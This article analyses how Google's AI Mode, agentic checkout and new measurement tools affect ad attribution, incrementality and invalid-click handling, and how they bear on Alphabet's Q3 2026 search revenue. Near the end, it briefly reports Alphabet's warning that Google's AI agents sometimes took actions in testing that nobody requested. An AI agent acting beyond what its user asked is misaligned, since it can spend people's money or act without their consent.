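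Last-click attribution, the simplest rule for crediting ads, assigns the whole sale to the last ad the buyer clicked, so a video that first made her want the product already got no credit. If she can now buy without clicking through to the shop, the last ad may get no credit either.

### What a UCP order reports

The retailer always knows about the sale itself because it creates the order. According to *What Is UCP?*, a guide by the web development company Numinix, the retailer then sends updates on the order's status to the Google service where she bought the shoes, so both companies have a confirmed order.

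It is less clear what reaches Google Ads, where the advertiser sees its results. Google's help page about UCP checkout does not explain how the order appears in ad reports or which ad gets the credit. Google's *How to onboard to the Universal Commerce Protocol in Merchant Center* describes a test environment and product feed alerts, and its *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center* adds a way to check that the connection works. Before those tools arrived, The Keyword reported that Google was still developing attribution and reporting for UCP sales.

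UCP's optional fields can carry the ad click along with the basket, so Google can connect an order to an ad. Google is also testing a feature that adds order records from a retailer's own systems to the sales reported by the retailer's website code, using transaction numbers to avoid double counting. Search Engine Land notes that the test covers only website sales, so it may not cover purchases made inside an ad.

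A retailer can count its own UCP orders and compare the total with the number Google Ads attributes to ads. If it received 50 UCP orders in a week and Google Ads attributes 30 to ads, the other 20 either came from unpaid listings or came from ads but weren't reported. The retailer can't tell which, but it can ask Google.

### Credited sales and extra sales

Even a perfect record of every ad and order would leave open how many of the buyers would have come anyway.

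Suppose a shop spends $1,000 on ads and Google credits them with 100 orders of $60. That is $6,000 of sales, a return on ad spend of 6. The shop then runs a holdout test, in which it randomly withholds its ads from some people and compares their orders with those of people who could see the ads. The 10,000 people who could see the ads placed the 100 orders, while another 10,000 who couldn't placed 80. The ads therefore produced 20 extra orders, worth $1,200, so the incremental return on ad spend is 1.2.

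If the shop earns $24 on each pair before advertising, the 20 extra orders bring in $480, and the shop loses $520 on the campaign. It would need an incremental return of 2.5 to break even. On the ordinary dashboard, the same campaign appears to have made a $1,400 profit.

Small tests are unreliable, though. With only 100 and 80 orders, the number of extra orders could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 46, and 46 would have made the ads profitable. With ten times the spending and orders, the plausible range for the incremental return narrows to between 0.7 and 1.7, and the shop can be fairly sure the ads lose money.

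Google's own tool for incrementality tests, Conversion Lift, requires at least 1,000 observed conversions and access through a Google representative, according to Google's *Set up Conversion Lift based on users*. This is one reason small shops struggle to measure incrementality.

John Chen, who manages Google's ad measurement products, gave other reasons in a video interview described by PPC Land (2026). A test reflects only the period in which it ran, so a result from spring may not apply to Black Friday. Testing also costs money, because the advertiser loses any sales the withheld ads might have produced.

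The second objection, that a holdout is expensive, applies only to advertisers whose ads bring in more profit than they cost. The shoe shop would have saved $1,000 by withholding its ads and lost only $480 of profit. Advertisers can't be sure whether a holdout will cost them money until they have run one.

### Google's new measures

At Marketing Live, Google presented five tools that bear on these gaps. Two of them were already available in some form.

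| Tool | Input | Output | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed Branded Searches | Who saw a YouTube or Demand Gen ad, and who then searched for the brand | Number of brand searches after the ad | Available worldwide since June, through a Google representative |
| Qualified Future Conversions | Ad interactions, early signs of interest and past sales | Forecast of sales up to 180 days ahead | Restricted pilot; no wider launch confirmed |
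| Campaign-type attribution | Sales and the ads that preceded them | All the sales to which Demand Gen contributed | Announced in May as rolling out |
| Meridian in Analytics 360 | Spending, sales and other data from several ad platforms | Estimated effect of each channel, and budget plans | Google listed it in May as available worldwide |
| AI performance insights | How brands appear in Google's AI services | A brand's share of voice against similar brands | Promised for five countries; no launch confirmed |

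**Attributed Branded Searches** counts people who search for a brand within a set period after seeing an ad. The period is seven days by default, and advertisers can set it from one to 30 days. Google's *Measuring branded searches (beta)* gives the example of someone who sees two YouTube ads for the same brand, one for a specific product and one for the brand in general, then searches for the product. The last ad they saw gets all the credit. Advertisers can see the count in their reports, but the help page says they can't set Google's automated bidding to aim for more of these searches.

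Google reported that each additional branded search after an ad brings an average of $31 in sales, according to PPC Land (2026). Because this is an average, it is unlikely to apply to a shop that sells $10 socks or to a sofa maker. The count of searches also includes people who would have searched anyway. For example, a woman who buys Nike shoes every year may see a Nike ad and search for Nike a day later, as she had planned.

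Google plans to add support for AI Mode but has given no date. Until that support is added, a shopper who sees the ad and then asks AI Mode about the brand may not be counted.

**Campaign-type attribution** shows every sale a Demand Gen campaign contributed to. Google introduced it because advertisers wanted to compare YouTube with social networks, which credit themselves with any sale their own ads touched. It makes that comparison fairer but makes sales totals less useful. If a shopper sees a YouTube ad, then an Instagram ad, and then clicks a search ad before buying, three reports may each count the same sale, and an advertiser who adds them up will overstate its sales.

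**Qualified Future Conversions** is the most ambitious of the five. Google normally credits an ad only with sales within a fixed period after someone clicks, often 30 days. Chen called this boundary "a little bit too arbitrary", because a sale on day 31 is much like one on day 29. The new measure works in two stages:

1. Within seven days of clicking an ad, the person has to do something that suggests the ad influenced her, such as searching for the brand, visiting its site or putting a product in a basket.
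2. If she does, Google counts the sales it expects over a longer period of up to 180 days.

The second stage forecasts purchases that may be months away. Google's *Qualified future conversions* describes it as using AI "to model the probability of a future purchase". It also refers to people who have seen an ad, whereas Chen spoke of people who had clicked one. The difference matters for video ads, which many people watch without clicking.

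Two of the three signs Chen listed can disappear in agentic shopping. If a shopper saves shoes in Universal Cart and pays there, the shop has no site visit or basket to report. Google could use the saved item as a sign instead, but has not announced it will.

**Meridian** is a marketing mix model, a statistical model of how a company's total sales change with its advertising. It doesn't need records of individual shoppers, which makes it attractive when those records are missing. The company enters its sales and its spending on each channel over a long period, often by region, along with other influences such as prices and promotions. If sales rise in the regions and weeks where the company spends more on TikTok, and nothing else explains the rise, the model attributes part of it to TikTok. Meridian is Bayesian, so it starts from existing beliefs about each channel, which can come from experiments,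 and adjusts them as data arrive.

Building a marketing mix model used to take a team of data scientists. Google released the code for its model, Meridian, to everyone in January 2025 and has now put the model inside Analytics 360, the paid version of its website analytics service for large companies. It can combine data from Google, TikTok, Pinterest and Snap. In an example that PPC Land (2026) describes, a $100,000 budget is expected to bring in $200,000 of extra revenue, and the model finds a split that would bring in $300,000.

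**AI performance insights** is meant for retailers who want to know whether Google's AI mentions them. It compares a brand's "share of voice" in AI services with that of similar brands. In May, Google promised it for the US, Canada, Australia, India and New Zealand. Google did not define the calculation in its announcement, but if AI Mode names running-shoe brands 200 times in a set of answers and 30 of those mentions are of one brand, that brand's share could be 15%. The result also depends on which brands count as similar, since a small shoe company would have a much larger share among other small companies than next to Nike.

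Share of voice does not measure sales. A brand could have a high share because AI Mode keeps mentioning it as the expensive option.

### Crew Clothing's 70%

Google's Gaurav Bhaya illustrated Qualified Future Conversions at Marketing Live with the example of Crew Clothing, a British retailer. Its YouTube campaign to find new customers looked flat over 30 days, but the new measure showed a 70% uplift in long-term conversions, according to PPC Land.

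The general idea is reasonable, since someone who discovers a clothing brand through a video in March may not need a new coat until September. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Marvin Clarifies AI Search and Qualified Future Conversions*, Google reports that about 70% of the sales from its standard campaigns fall within the usual period, compared with about 50% for Performance Max and 40% for Demand Gen. An advertiser that compares these campaigns after 30 days will underrate Demand Gen.

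But Google did not give the number of sales behind the 70% uplift or the baseline it used. If the uplift means that Google counted 170 sales over the longer period for every 100 in the first 30 days, it is less impressive than it sounds, because counting for longer can only add sales, which makes some uplift almost certain. At the Demand Gen average, 100 sales in the usual period would imply 250 in total, an uplift of 150%.

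If Google instead compared the campaign's expected sales with what would have happened without it, 70% would be an excellent result. Google has published nothing to suggest that it made this comparison.

Crew Clothing also appears in a case study by Fospha, a measurement company that worked with Google and the retailer on a series of structured tests. Fospha reports that Crew's revenue grew 69% in a year. This doesn't confirm the earlier figure, because it covers the retailer's whole revenue, which could have grown for many other reasons.

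### What would verify the forecast

In its forecast, Google claims both that the predicted sales will happen and that the ads will have caused them. These claims need separate tests.

Google could easily check the first by saving the forecast it made for Crew Clothing in May, waiting 180 days, and comparing the forecast with what the same people bought. It already does something similar with modelled conversions, its estimates of sales that it can't observe directly. According to Google's *Your guide to conversion modeling*, the company applies its model to sales it has observed and compares the estimates with the real numbers.

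Mid-November marked 180 days since Marketing Live, so Google could have published a comparison for its pilot advertisers by now, but it does not appear to have done so. In September, the marketing agency Relevant Audience noted in *Google's Qualified Future Conversions* (2026) that Google had not given an accuracy figure or clarified whether the forecasts would influence automated bidding.

The screenshots Google released show three campaigns with very different forecasts but exactly 20,854 ordinary conversions each, so the numbers are probably invented for display. On stage, Google mentioned validation work with the data company TransUnion, but in connection with YouTube's Demand Gen campaigns, not this forecast.

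An accurate forecast could still overstate the ads' effect. Suppose Google predicts that 50 people who saw a Crew ad and searched for the brand will buy something within six months, and 50 do. If 40 of them were regular customers who would have bought anyway, the forecast was correct but the ads produced only ten sales. Search Engine Journal reports that some advertisers worry about this, and that Google's Ginny Marvin replied only that the measure supplements existing ones.

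Only a holdout as long as the forecast period would settle the question. Crew would have to withhold its ads from some people for months, which is costly, and some of them would see the ads on another device anyway. Crew could reduce the cost by withholding the ads for one month and tracking both groups' purchases for the next five.

### When the seller of ads also measures them

MediaCat's *Ad formats* asked whether Google was looking to "mark its own homework". Google earns more when advertisers believe its ads work, and nearly every choice in a measurement tool affects that belief. For example, measuring over 180 days instead of 30 makes ads look better, and counting people who only saw an ad makes video look better.

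These choices may be justified, since a 30-day limit does undervalue ads for sofas and university courses. But an advertiser can't tell from the result whether a change corrects an undercount or only makes the ads look more effective, because both raise the reported figure.

Meridian's code is public, so outsiders can inspect how the model works, and a company that distrusts Google can run its own copy with its own assumptions. This is a safeguard against a model secretly built to favour YouTube. Qualified Future Conversions lacks this safeguard because Google has not published its method.

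Google also plans to feed those forecasts into Meridian. PPC Land warned that this could be circular, since Google would be using a prediction from its own ad data to help judge the value of its own ads. If the forecasts were too high, the error could carry over into the mix model, and the two tools' results would then seem to confirm each other.

A model built in good faith with public code can also be wrong. A researcher at Zalando, the European fashion retailer, found in August that standard mix modelling overstated the returns from paid search by about 2.5 times, compared with experiments. Search ads are especially easy to misjudge because spending on them follows demand. When the weather turns cold, more people search for boots, so the shop gets more clicks, pays Google more and sells more boots. A model that doesn't account for the weather will attribute the extra sales to the ads.

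Geographic experiments avoid this. The advertiser switches its ads off in some randomly chosen regions, leaves them on in others and compares total sales. Google offers a tool for this called Meridian GeoX, which it promotes as a way to anchor marketing "in causal reality". The advertiser can also use the results to correct the mix model.

This kind of test also suits agentic shopping particularly well, because the shop ships every order and has the delivery address even when the shopper paid inside Google. Suppose a shoe shop sells 5,000 pairs in the regions with ads and 4,700 in similar regions without them. The ads account for roughly 300 pairs, wherever people bought them. The shop doesn't need to know who clicked on what, and it can calculate the difference itself without trusting Google's count. But regions differ for reasons unrelated to advertising, so a small effect is hard to detect,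 and a shop that sells in only one city can't run the test.

Outside auditors are another check. The Media Rating Council (MRC), an American industry body, accredits companies that measure audiences and ads. Its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) suggests questions for advertisers to ask any company that measures with AI, such as what the company treats as the truth when it builds a model, how it checks the model in use, and whether an outsider has validated the method. Google has not yet publicly answered most of these questions about its sales forecast.

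Chen advises using attribution, experiments and mix models together, because each has different weaknesses. Attribution changes daily and can guide small adjustments, while the other two typically run quarterly or yearly. He declined to say which to follow when they conflict. His advice is sensible, but a well-run experiment deserves more weight than the others in deciding whether to buy the ads at all. PPC Land added that Google now provides all three tools Chen recommends.

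### When the visitor is software

*AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports data from HUMAN Security, which detects bots. On the websites it protects, traffic from AI agents grew 2.6-fold between September and October 2026. Meta's Muse sent 59% of the requests, and three OpenAI products sent about 30%. The agents mostly browsed. Product and search pages received 85% of the requests, and checkout pages received 1.9%. Checkout requests roughly doubled, but they grew more slowly than total agent traffic, so their share must have fallen.

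Microsoft's website analytics tool, Clarity, seems to show the opposite. It recorded a checkout in 25% of agent sessions and 15% of human ones, according to *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans* (Rijo, 2026). Both results can be right, because HUMAN counted requests and Clarity counted sessions. If an agent opens 49 product pages and one checkout page in a session, checkout makes up 2% of its requests but appears in 100% of its sessions. It is also unclear from Clarity's data whether the agent or its owner pressed the checkout button, since the two can share a browser.

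Neither company counted ad clicks, but agents can make them. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Atlas browser could drain ad budgets by mimicking human clicks* reported a software company's warning that clicks from OpenAI's AI browser look the same as a person's, so advertisers could pay for them without knowing they came from an agent.

The imaginary shoe shop from earlier sections pays 80 cents a click and makes three sales from every 100 clicks, so it spends about $27 on ads per sale. If agents add 50 clicks and buy nothing, the cost per sale rises to $40. If one of those 50 clicks leads to a sale, the cost is $30, only about $3 more than before. The increase depends on how many of the agents are acting for someone who will buy.

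A shop can also make the opposite mistake and treat a customer's agent as fraudulent. If it blocks all automated visitors, it may turn away a customer who has told her agent to buy a pair of shoes today.

Google's rules on invalid traffic were written for an older kind of bot. Google's *About invalid traffic* defines it as traffic that "doesn't represent genuine interest" in the business. Its examples include software that mimics human browsing, but not shopping agents specifically. A shopping agent is software that browses like a person, but its owner may be genuinely interested in the business.

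Google removes the charge for any invalid click it finds before the monthly bill. For those it finds later, it gives a credit "where appropriate and possible". Advertisers can ask Google to investigate clicks from the past 60 days, but it won't confirm whether a particular click was valid, because fraudsters could use the answer to avoid detection. That is a fair reason, but it means a shop can't find out how Google classified a visit from Muse.

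Google may remove a click as invalid but still count the sale that followed, according to Google's *Invalid clicks*, which is why some reports show more conversions than clicks. If Google filtered an agent's click and the agent's owner then bought the shoes, the shop would get the sale without paying for the click.

In November, Google added a summary of invalid traffic to advertisers' accounts. Osmundson (2026) writes in *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card* that it shows estimated savings and credits, with reports for each campaign. Google has reported a 40% cut in invalid traffic from deceptive ad placements after it began using large language models to find them. Those placements trick people into clicking, which is a different problem from agents that click for a customer.

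The industry has not agreed on how to treat such agents. HUMAN Security classifies their ad interactions under existing categories of invalid traffic. The MRC lists "agentic validity" among its unresolved "grey-areas". The term refers to how to count an ad when an agent sees it and a person is involved. The MRC expects to finish its AI standards in stages by early 2027. PPC Land (2026) reported that IAB Tech Lab, which develops technical standards for online advertising, published draft guidance on managing AI bots in May. That guidance is meant for publishers deciding which bots to admit. Until the MRC finishes, a measurement company can justify treating the same agent as either fraudulent or a customer.

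### Can advertisers see AI Mode separately?

After Marketing Live, Marvin confirmed that Google reports ads in AI Mode and AI Overviews together with other ads at the top of the page. Google was still considering what separate reports should contain, according to Search Engine Land's *Ginny Marvin clarifies AI Max, AI Search ads*. Adthena found no separate reporting in late August, and Google does not appear to have introduced any since.

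Advertisers who use AI Max can see some related information in reports on search terms, keywords, ad material and landing pages, according to Google's *About reporting in AI Max for Search campaigns*. A long, conversational search term may be a sign that someone used AI Mode, but people type long questions into ordinary search too. The ad text is also hard to study. Adthena collected 35,892 ads from AI Mode in two weeks of August and found that Google assembled a new headline for almost every conversation.

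Without this breakdown, a shop can miss a large difference in how often AI Mode clicks lead to a sale. Suppose it gets 900 clicks from ordinary search, of which 5% lead to a sale, and 100 from AI Mode. If 10% of the AI Mode clicks lead to a sale, the combined rate is 5.5%. If only 2% do, it is 4.7%. AI Mode clicks produce five times as many sales in the first case as in the second, but the shop sees only a small difference in the combined rate, which could easily be due to chance.

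Since June, websites have been able to see how often they appear without paying in Google's AI features, including AI Mode and AI Overviews. The figures are in a dedicated report, which Google announced in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). Shops get no separate count for the ads they pay for in those features, and they can't get one by experiment because they can't opt out of AI Mode alone.

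## What Google's results showed by autumn 2026

Advertisers can't see how AI Mode ads perform on their own, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, doesn't tell investors what AI Mode earns either. Investors did get a clue on 28 October 2026, when Alphabet reported its results for July to September. Schindler told analysts that AI Mode queries earned less than ordinary ones and that their rapid growth had helped to slow the search business. The next day Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their worst day since the company listed in 2004, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Is AI Mode doomed?*

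### A strong quarter, except in search

Alphabet's revenue rose 25% to $127.58 billion and its operating income rose 30%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Cloud, which sells computing power and AI services to companies, doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion.

"Google Search & other", the part of the business that includes search ads, took in $63.35 billion in the third quarter. That was 12% more than a year earlier, down from growth of 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. At 17% growth, it would have taken in about $2.8 billion more. Analysts had expected $64.85 billion, as Ehsan (2026) noted in *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search*.

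Search revenue was almost the same as in the second quarter, when it was $63.27 billion. In 2025, it rose 4% to 5% between the same two quarters.

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, but he did not give the rate (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*).

### Why the shares fell

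Alphabet's spending gave investors other reasons to sell. The company spent a record $51.4 billion in three months on data centres and other long-term investments, about $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in. Analysts had expected a shortfall of about $2.7 billion. Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi said this spending would "increase significantly" in 2027 (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*).

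Alphabet's profit also fell short of expectations, at $2.12 a share when analysts had expected about $3.01. A fall in the value of its investments in other companies accounted for 55 cents of the 89-cent gap.

David Wagner, a portfolio manager quoted by Huamani, was impressed by Google Cloud but said that "investors need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating". Advertising still brings in about 64% of Alphabet's revenue, so a weaker search business would leave less money for data centres. It is impossible to tell from the share price how much of the fall was due to AI Mode.

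### The causes Google gave

Schindler named four causes of the slowdown since the second quarter and called currency movements the largest. Some retailers in the Asia-Pacific region had cut their advertising after the EU ended an exemption for low-value imports. Media and entertainment companies were spending less now that the football World Cup was over, and AI Mode queries were growing quickly but earning less. Ashkenazi added that search growth had sped up in late 2025, which made the comparison with a year earlier harder.

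Duane Forrester (2026) estimates in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn't Follow* that currency explains one or two points of the five-point drop in search's growth. He bases this on Alphabet's total growth, which currency raised by about a point in the second quarter and slightly reduced in the third. Google doesn't publish a currency-adjusted figure for search alone. Forrester runs a company that measures how visible brands are in AI answers, and he discloses this interest in the subject.

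On that estimate, most of the slowdown had other causes, but AI Mode may not have been a big one. When Ashkenazi discussed the harder comparison, she mentioned "about 3 points of growth". If the comparison reduced growth by that much, it and currency together would account for four or five points of the five-point slowdown, leaving at most one for AI Mode, the World Cup and the Asian retailers combined. These estimates are rough, and the rise in queries may have hidden a larger loss from AI Mode.

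### Clicks and prices

Alphabet's quarterly filing with US regulators shows that people clicked on 8% more ads than a year earlier and that the average click cost advertisers 4% more, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Together, these increases amount to growth of about 12% (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123), which matches the growth in search revenue.

The match makes sense because all three figures cover "Google Search & other". That category includes clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, so the figures cover more than the search page. They also don't show AI Mode separately.

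Growth slowed mostly because clicks grew more slowly, while the cost per click kept rising at roughly the same rate. Clicks rose 11% over the first nine months of 2026 but only 8% in the last three of those months, so they must have grown by about 12 or 13% in the first half of the year. The cost per click rose 4% over the nine months.

This fits awkwardly with Schindler's emphasis on currency. A weaker euro reduces the dollars Google receives for a click in Germany but not the number of clicks, so a currency effect should appear in the price per click. Because the published percentages are rounded, they are consistent with a currency effect of up to about 1.5 percentage points, close to Forrester's estimate. The effect could be larger if advertisers were paying more per click in their own currencies. Schindler was also comparing the third quarter with the second alone, not with the whole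 first half.

Growth in clicks could have slowed because AI Mode gave people fewer ads to click on or because Asian retailers bought fewer ads, and the filing doesn't show which.

Paid clicks grew more slowly while queries grew faster, so the trend in paid clicks per query worsened. The ratio may have fallen, but nobody outside Google can calculate it without Pichai's growth rate for queries.

### How more searches can earn less per search

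Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary query earns Google 10 cents and an AI Mode query earns 5. If AI Mode's share of queries rises from 10% to 20%, average revenue per query falls about 5%, from 9.5 cents to 9.

Whether Google loses money depends on where the extra AI Mode queries came from:

| | Before | AI Mode replaces ordinary queries | AI Mode adds new queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | 900 | 800 | 900 |
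| AI Mode queries | 100 | 200 | 225 |
| Google's revenue | $95 | $90 | $101.25 |
| Revenue per query | 9.5 cents | 9 cents | 9 cents |

Revenue per query falls by the same amount in both cases, but Google loses $5 in the first and gains $6.25 in the second. Google prefers the second account, in which AI expands how people use Search, but Schindler's explanation suggests that at least some of the first is happening too. Extra queries that earn a little can't reduce revenue, so if AI Mode slowed search revenue growth, some people must have used it in place of ordinary searches that would have earned more.

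Query growth also depends on what Google counts as a query. A shopper who once typed "running shoes wide feet" may now ask AI Mode four questions, about fit, price, delivery and colour. If Google counts each of them, queries can grow very fast without any increase in shopping. Pichai also said that one in five AI Mode queries uses voice, images or documents, but advertisers pay for clicks whatever form the query takes.

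### More ads in the conversation

Google's answer is to show more ads in AI Mode. On the call, Schindler pointed to the expansion abroad and to what Google calls multi-turn ads, which appear after follow-up questions in the US.

Suppose the shoe shopper's single search used to earn Google 10 cents. Now she asks four questions in a conversation, and an ad after the first answer earns Google 6 cents, 4 cents less than before. If another ad after the third answer earns 5 cents, Google makes 11 cents from her, even though the average question earns less than 3 cents. Multi-turn ads could therefore solve Google's problem even if revenue per query stays far below its old level.

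The second ad may also take a click that the first would have received, in which case it adds little. And Google has to avoid the "trust problem" that Taylor warned about, since a shopper who sees ads after every other question may switch to another service.

Expansion abroad could help more quickly. *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google had not shown ads in AI Mode outside the US until this expansion. If so, AI Mode answers in other countries carried no ads in the third quarter, and part of the gap in revenue per query between AI Mode and ordinary search may be due to the absence of ads there rather than to how well the ads work. For example, if half of AI Mode queries came from the US and earned as much as ordinary ones, and the rest earned nothing, the average AI Mode query would earn half as much as an ordinary one.

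The ad formats Google presented in May could also bring in revenue, but most were still in testing or had not launched.

### Agents and Universal Cart

The third-quarter results contain almost no information about purchases by AI agents because the quarter ended on 30 September, two weeks before Universal Cart reached US shoppers and almost seven weeks before Gemini Tasks could buy things. AI Mode mostly gives advice, so people asking AI for information slowed Google's revenue, rather than people having AI shop for them.

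Executives do not appear to have told investors when Universal Cart or Google's shopping agents would earn money. Google has not announced a commission, so for now the cart could earn money only indirectly, for instance by bringing people back to Search, where they see ads.

The filing does mention agents as a risk. Rijo reports that Alphabet warned investors that Google's AI agents had sometimes done things in testing that nobody had asked them to do. That is a good reason for Google to keep asking people for confirmation before an agent spends their money.

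### An early stage or a lasting loss?

Google expects AI Mode to earn more per query over time. Schindler argued that many AI Mode queries come from people early in their research, who are less likely to buy at once. Librarian Capital (2026), an investment newsletter, similarly argued in *Alphabet* that AI searches do earn money and that other factors slowed the quarter. AI Overviews offer some precedent. According to PPC Land, Schindler in July described earnings from queries with those summaries as "encouraging", even as Google showed them on more commercial queries, but he gave no figure.

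Duane Forrester is more pessimistic. He points out that the World Cup is over, currencies can recover and advertisers can adapt to new import rules, while AI Mode keeps growing because Google promotes it. AI Mode is the only cause on Schindler's list that Forrester expects to grow each quarter. A possible mechanism, according to Ehsan, is that a long written answer may leave less room for paid links than a page of results.

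Growth in AI Mode doesn't have to mean a growing loss, although Forrester is right that AI Mode is a different kind of cause. In the illustration above, Google could double AI Mode's share from 10% to 20% and still earn 9.5 cents per query if earnings per AI Mode query rose 50% in the same time, from 5 cents to 7.5. That increase is possible with new countries and several ads per conversation, though it would be quick.

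If the gap never closed, the loss would depend on how much searching moved to AI Mode. The loss would stop growing once AI Mode's share settled, but revenue per query would stay lower. At the extreme, if people used AI Mode for every query, revenue per query would fall from 9.5 cents to 5. Scarcer ad places might offset some of the loss by raising the price of a click. The 4% rise in the cost per click is not yet a clear sign of that, but AI Mode may still be too small to move the average.

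Google could also recover some revenue by steering people back to ordinary search. On 30 October a user named Len Raleigh posted that the AI Mode button had disappeared from one of his browser sessions, and some news sites linked this to the fall in the shares. This was a single report, and Search Engine Roundtable could not reproduce it. As Rijo points out, Google has moved the entrances to AI Mode around for more than a year, and it was adding ads to AI Mode that same week. Steering people away from AI Mode would also be risky, because they can ask ChatGPT instead.

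### The figures that would settle it

The two readings predict different things about the US, where Google has shown ads in AI Mode for longest. If the problem is an early stage, revenue per AI Mode query there should rise as new formats arrive. If answers simply leave fewer paid clicks, it should stay well below that of ordinary search, however many formats Google adds. To check, investors would need three figures for each country:

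- AI Mode's share of all queries
- the revenue per query in AI Mode and in ordinary search
- the share of AI Mode answers that contain ads, and how often people click on them

Google publishes none of these. Its quarterly figures for clicks and prices will still be indirect evidence, but a good result could also come from a recovering currency or a busy Christmas.

Even revenue per query could be misleading because, like last-click attribution, it ignores the earlier steps that led to the click. Someone who spends a week comparing fridges in AI Mode may then search for one model in ordinary search and click an ad. The revenue is counted under ordinary search, though AI Mode may have helped the shopper decide. If many people shop this way, as Schindler's argument about early research implies, AI Mode is worth more to Google than the revenue from its own ads.

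A fairer comparison would measure total ad revenue per person. Google could hide the AI Mode button from a random group for several months and compare that group with everyone else. If people without the button brought in more on average, AI Mode would be costing Google money. Google has not said whether Raleigh's missing button was part of such a test.
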